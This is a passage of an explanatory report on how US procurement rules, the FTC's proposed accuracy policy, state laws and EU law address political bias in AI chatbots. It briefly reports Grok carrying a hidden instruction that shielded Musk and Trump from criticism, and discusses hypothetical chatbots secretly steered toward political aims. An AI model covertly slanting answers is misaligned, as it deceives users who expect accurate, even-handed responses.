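- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, known risks and test scores
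- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles

An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can also ask for any of the following:

- system prompts, content filters and details of training that affect accuracy
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired political prompts
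- scores for accuracy, honesty and helpfulness, in several languages if necessary
- tools for customizing the model, comparing its answers or tracing its sources
- changes that a reseller made to another company's model
- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must treat the requirements as material to each contract, so they can cancel the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

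A vendor could supply all four required items without measuring political bias. A system card need not include a bias score, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does not list political bias among its main safety findings. The reporting channel will catch some bad answers, but it will miss cases where a model helps one political side more than another, because no single user can see the difference. The memo also sets no passing score, and it does not require an independent audit or require agencies to publish what they receive.

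### One department's contract

Agencies can ask for more than the minimum, as the Department of Energy does in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting officers. For contracts in which AI is a main part of the purchase, the letter includes a clause that prohibits a model's default answers from consistently helping or hurting any party, ideology or viewpoint.

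The contractor has to test for ideological bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and confirm every year that the model still complies. It must also give advance notice of changes to the model, its training data or its safety policies that are likely to affect neutrality. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor has to fix it at no extra cost. If the contractor fails to do so, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract.

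The notice requirement partly makes up for testing only once a year. GPT-5's behavior in conversations with delusional users changed drastically between August and October 2025, and a yearly test could easily miss a change like that.

The letter's guidance mentions "independent testing", but under the clause the contractor runs the tests and gives the government a summary on request. The clause is also unclear about who writes the test questions, because it refers to test suites as "Contractor provided", "government approved" and "Government-defined".

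Taken literally, the ban on disfavoring any viewpoint conflicts with truth-seeking, because an accurate answer about vaccines disfavors the view that they cause autism. The ban also applies only to default behavior, so it doesn't cover political sycophancy.

For now, the letter excludes the contracts under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department found the policy too complicated to apply to research and promised further guidance.

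### Bias as deception

Federal purchasing rules apply only to what the government buys. The FTC's proposal would apply Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, to products that companies sell to everyone else. The proposal follows from a different order, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, in which Trump told the agency to explain when the ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

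A statement, omission or practice is deceptive under Section 5 if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choices. According to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FTC reasons that AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim to do what users ask as accurately as possible. A company that secretly steers answers toward some other goal would therefore mislead them.

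The FTC gives the example of a developer who trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". The FTC does not object to hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, unless a company misrepresents how often they occur.

A company can comply by disclosing its aims, but only if the disclosure is prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A line in the terms of service may not be enough. The table applies the theory to hypothetical cases about the minimum wage.

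| What happens | Probable result under the proposal |
|---|---|
| A company advertises objective answers but secretly trains its chatbot to favor a $15 minimum wage | Possible deception |
| The company mentions this only in its terms of service | Still possible deception |
| The company tells users clearly and repeatedly | Probably no deception |
| The chatbot invents a study about job losses | No deception, unless the company misstated the risk |
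| The chatbot favors the raise because its training text did | Unclear, since nobody steered it |

An outside auditor could not distinguish the first case from the last, because the answers might be identical. The FTC would need internal documents, training instructions or testimony to prove deliberate steering. Audits would still help it decide which companies to investigate.

The FTC's two sitting commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the agency's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), according to its announcement (FTC, 2026). The comment period closed on July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal, with no effective date. Even a final version would not have the force of law. It would announce how the agency intends to use its existing powers, and a court would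 decide whether Section 5 extends as far as the statement claims.

### The free-speech objection

Groups that often disagree on other AI policy questions argue that the government should not judge the political content of a chatbot's answers. They rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws on social media. Texas had argued that it could correct a slant against conservatives in the platforms' feeds. The Court wrote that it is "no job for government" to decide the right balance of private expression.

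The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organization, argues that an AI developer makes the same kind of editorial choice as a platform or newspaper when it decides what its model should and should not write. It cites OpenAI's Model Spec, which rules out erotica and extremist agendas and calls for evidence-based answers from reliable sources.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the FTC's policy to a federal agency announcing that newspapers promise the truth, then ordering any paper with an undisclosed ideology to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. They also say that the FTC has singled out one side by naming "equity" and "historical injustices" as suspect goals, and that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

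The free-market R Street Institute shares the FTC's worry about state regulation but reaches a similar conclusion about speech. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, compare chatbots to video games, which can promote political values without disclosing them before sale. They also argue that customers can learn about a chatbot's slant from published tests, and cite the Washington Post's. Such tests are some help, but the Post's instructions made GPT-5.5 look much more one-sided than it otherwise was, so a customer who relied on the test would have been misled.

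Arnold & Porter think the FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. The agency has already acted against exaggerated claims about an AI "robot lawyer" and an AI text detector. In a partly supportive comment, Sayyed (2026) agrees that AI products are not exempt from Section 5.

TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, thinks the reply fails when the claim is about objectivity. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, recall a 2004 petition asking the FTC to investigate Fox News for its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The FTC's chairman declined because the agency could not judge the slogan without judging the news. Encyclopedia publishers promised impartiality even more boldly, and the FTC acted against them over sales practices but never over bias. It has occasionally challenged book advertising,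 but over claims it could check, such as a publisher's assurance in the 1960s that readers of its health guide could prevent most diseases.

Distinguishing specific claims from vague ones is useful because specific claims are easier to disprove. If a company advertised that its chatbot had scored 99 percent on a named test of even-handedness, but its own records showed 80 percent, the FTC could prove the claim false without deciding what a neutral answer is. A claim that the chatbot is "truth-seeking" would be much harder to disprove. But a policy that punishes only specific claims gives companies a reason to make vague ones and to avoid publishing bias scores.

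Requiring disclosure also raises a free-speech problem. Courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts, but a statement that one's product puts ideology ahead of accuracy is closer to an admission of fault. The ACLU notes that courts have repeatedly rejected attempts to make online companies give their views on politically charged subjects, including a California law about social media moderation.

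Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF consider some other disclosures more likely to survive:

- **Model cards.** Many developers already publish these summaries, though without a standard format.
- **System prompts.** The text already exists, so a company would not have to write anything new or take a side. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported some degree of disclosure.
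- **Test results.** The groups think mandatory scores would be premature, because many AI tests don't reliably measure what they are supposed to.

Test results are the most informative disclosure, because only they can show how a model treats the two sides of a dispute, but they are also in the weakest legal position.

The purchasing rules are easier to defend legally than the FTC's proposal. The same three groups accept that the order on federal purchasing "may well be permissible", because a government can generally choose which speech it adopts as its own.

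### No unaltered model to return to

ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), another law firm's analysis, raises a separate, practical objection to the FTC's title, which refers to the "suppression" of accuracy. That wording implies that a company has tampered with an accurate underlying model, and the analysis argues that this reflects a misunderstanding of how companies build AI systems.

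Pre-training alone doesn't produce a useful assistant, and at every stage of post-training someone has to choose which answers count as better. There is no earlier, neutral version to restore, because even the pre-trained model reflects whatever text the developer collected.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that a single statement can be accurate or inaccurate, but that it makes little sense to describe a language model's behavior as a whole that way. They compare it to asking whether a search engine's algorithm is "accurate". A chatbot's answer to a question about the minimum wage could begin with workers' pay or with employers' costs and be entirely accurate either way.

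This objection does not depend on the First Amendment. It would also apply in a country without one, and it applies to the neutrality terms in federal contracts. The free-speech objection would remain even with a perfect measure of bias, because the issue would then be whether the government may enforce that measure.

The lack of a neutral baseline is a serious problem for a case about a chatbot's general lean, which may come from thousands of small choices. It matters less when the chatbot has a specific hidden instruction. In February 2025, for example, Grok had an instruction that shielded Musk and Trump from criticism in its answers, although xAI has marketed Grok as "truth-seeking". An investigator could see that the instruction conflicts with the slogan without knowing what a perfectly neutral Grok would say.

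The FTC's theory is therefore most plausible for deliberate, documented steering on a particular subject. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) lists changing answers in response to political pressure as another example from the proposal. The FTC would find that principle awkward to apply, because a company might well change its model's answers out of fear of the FTC.

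### Civil rights law and the states

The civil rights groups are mainly concerned about a different use of AI, the automated systems that employers, landlords and lenders use to sort applicants. Some states want to prevent those systems from discriminating. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in Reuters' *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the proposal could affect companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers.

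The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other organizations, objects that the FTC cites no case of a company deceiving a consumer by complying with a state AI law or civil rights protections. Companies might weaken their safeguards against discrimination because they could no longer assume that obeying state law was safe.

The Committee also disputes the FTC's premise that consumers trust AI systems to pursue users' objectives. Polls partly support the Committee, since about half of the adults in the AP-NORC survey had little or no confidence in such information. But people who distrust a chatbot's accuracy may not suspect a hidden political aim, so the polls don't establish what a reasonable consumer expects.

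The ACLU's position rests on the distinction between speech and conduct. In its view, a chatbot's essay about housing policy is speech, which the government should not regulate. Rejecting a tenant is conduct, and a state can prohibit discrimination in that decision whether a person or a program makes it. The FTC would take nearly the opposite approach.

The FTC's main example of a harmful state law is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The FTC believes the law could lead companies to distort answers because it may hold them liable when customers use their products in discriminatory ways. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that the original act required protections against algorithmic discrimination but did not expressly require ideological bias. Colorado replaced most of the act in May 2026, and the new version had not taken effect when the FTC's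 comment period closed, so it is a weak example of a law that already forces chatbots to deceive people.

Some of the FTC's critics share its dislike of such laws. The libertarian Cato Institute credits the proposal with drawing attention to free-speech problems in state legislation, but urges restraint by the agency. Purnell and Thierer want Congress to set one national framework, and cite a count of more than 1,800 pending AI bills, mostly in the states.

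The state laws now in force do little about political bias. Two California laws took effect in January 2026. One requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and the other requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The first could help researchers trace the source of a model's political lean, but neither requires companies to test for one.

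New York City has gone further on a different kind of bias. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

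If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The ACLU sees no free-speech problem with this law, because hiring is conduct.

The law shows that a government can make independent bias audits compulsory. Similar audits of political answers would be harder to require, because a hiring tool produces a yes or a no that anyone can count, while an auditor of chatbots would first have to choose a standard: objectivity, even-handedness or equal approval. A law that made that choice would face the free-speech objection.

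### What European law covers

Purnell and Thierer accuse the Trump administration of inconsistency, because it condemns European governments for policing speech on American platforms while the FTC proposes to police American chatbots. European law regulates the companies more heavily, but it does not require chatbots to be politically neutral.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and, in most cases, to keep technical documentation. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. The act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

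Under the EU AI Act, systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, and the act's preamble mentions harm to democratic processes. A strong political lean in a very popular chatbot could arguably qualify, but the act does not list political bias as a risk in itself.

A voluntary code of practice gives developers more detailed instructions, including four risks they should always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest to political bias, and covers strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations. A chatbot secretly instructed to change voters' minds would fit that description much better than one that habitually gives three reasons for a higher minimum wage and one against.

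The act has stricter rules for AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. The word "intended" probably excludes general chatbots, even if they sometimes recommend a candidate. Grok, for example, readily chose candidates in Convovo's test, but it is not marketed as a tool for influencing elections.

Independent testing plays a limited role in these rules. The act lets developers evaluate their own models. The code also calls for its signatories to use outside evaluators, with some exceptions, but these evaluators concentrate on the four named risks. Most of the detailed reporting goes to the Commission, not the public.

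The Digital Services Act comes closer to a system of public audits. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. Each year, these services must assess the risks they create, including negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes", and take steps to reduce them. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit, publish reports on the results, and give approved researchers access to data.

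A systematic political slant could fall under civic discourse, particularly before an election. But the auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, such as assessing its risks properly. A company could identify political slant as a risk, describe reasonable countermeasures and pass even if its AI's answers still leaned one way. The auditor does not have to send matched requests from both sides or ask voters to rate the answers.

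The Digital Services Act was written for platforms and search engines, and a stand-alone chatbot fits neither category neatly. A chatbot that searches the web comes closest to being a search engine. The same model can therefore fall under different rules depending on where people use it. When Grok replies to a post on X, it is part of a platform that must be audited every year, but the law may not require an audit of the answers it gives in its own app.
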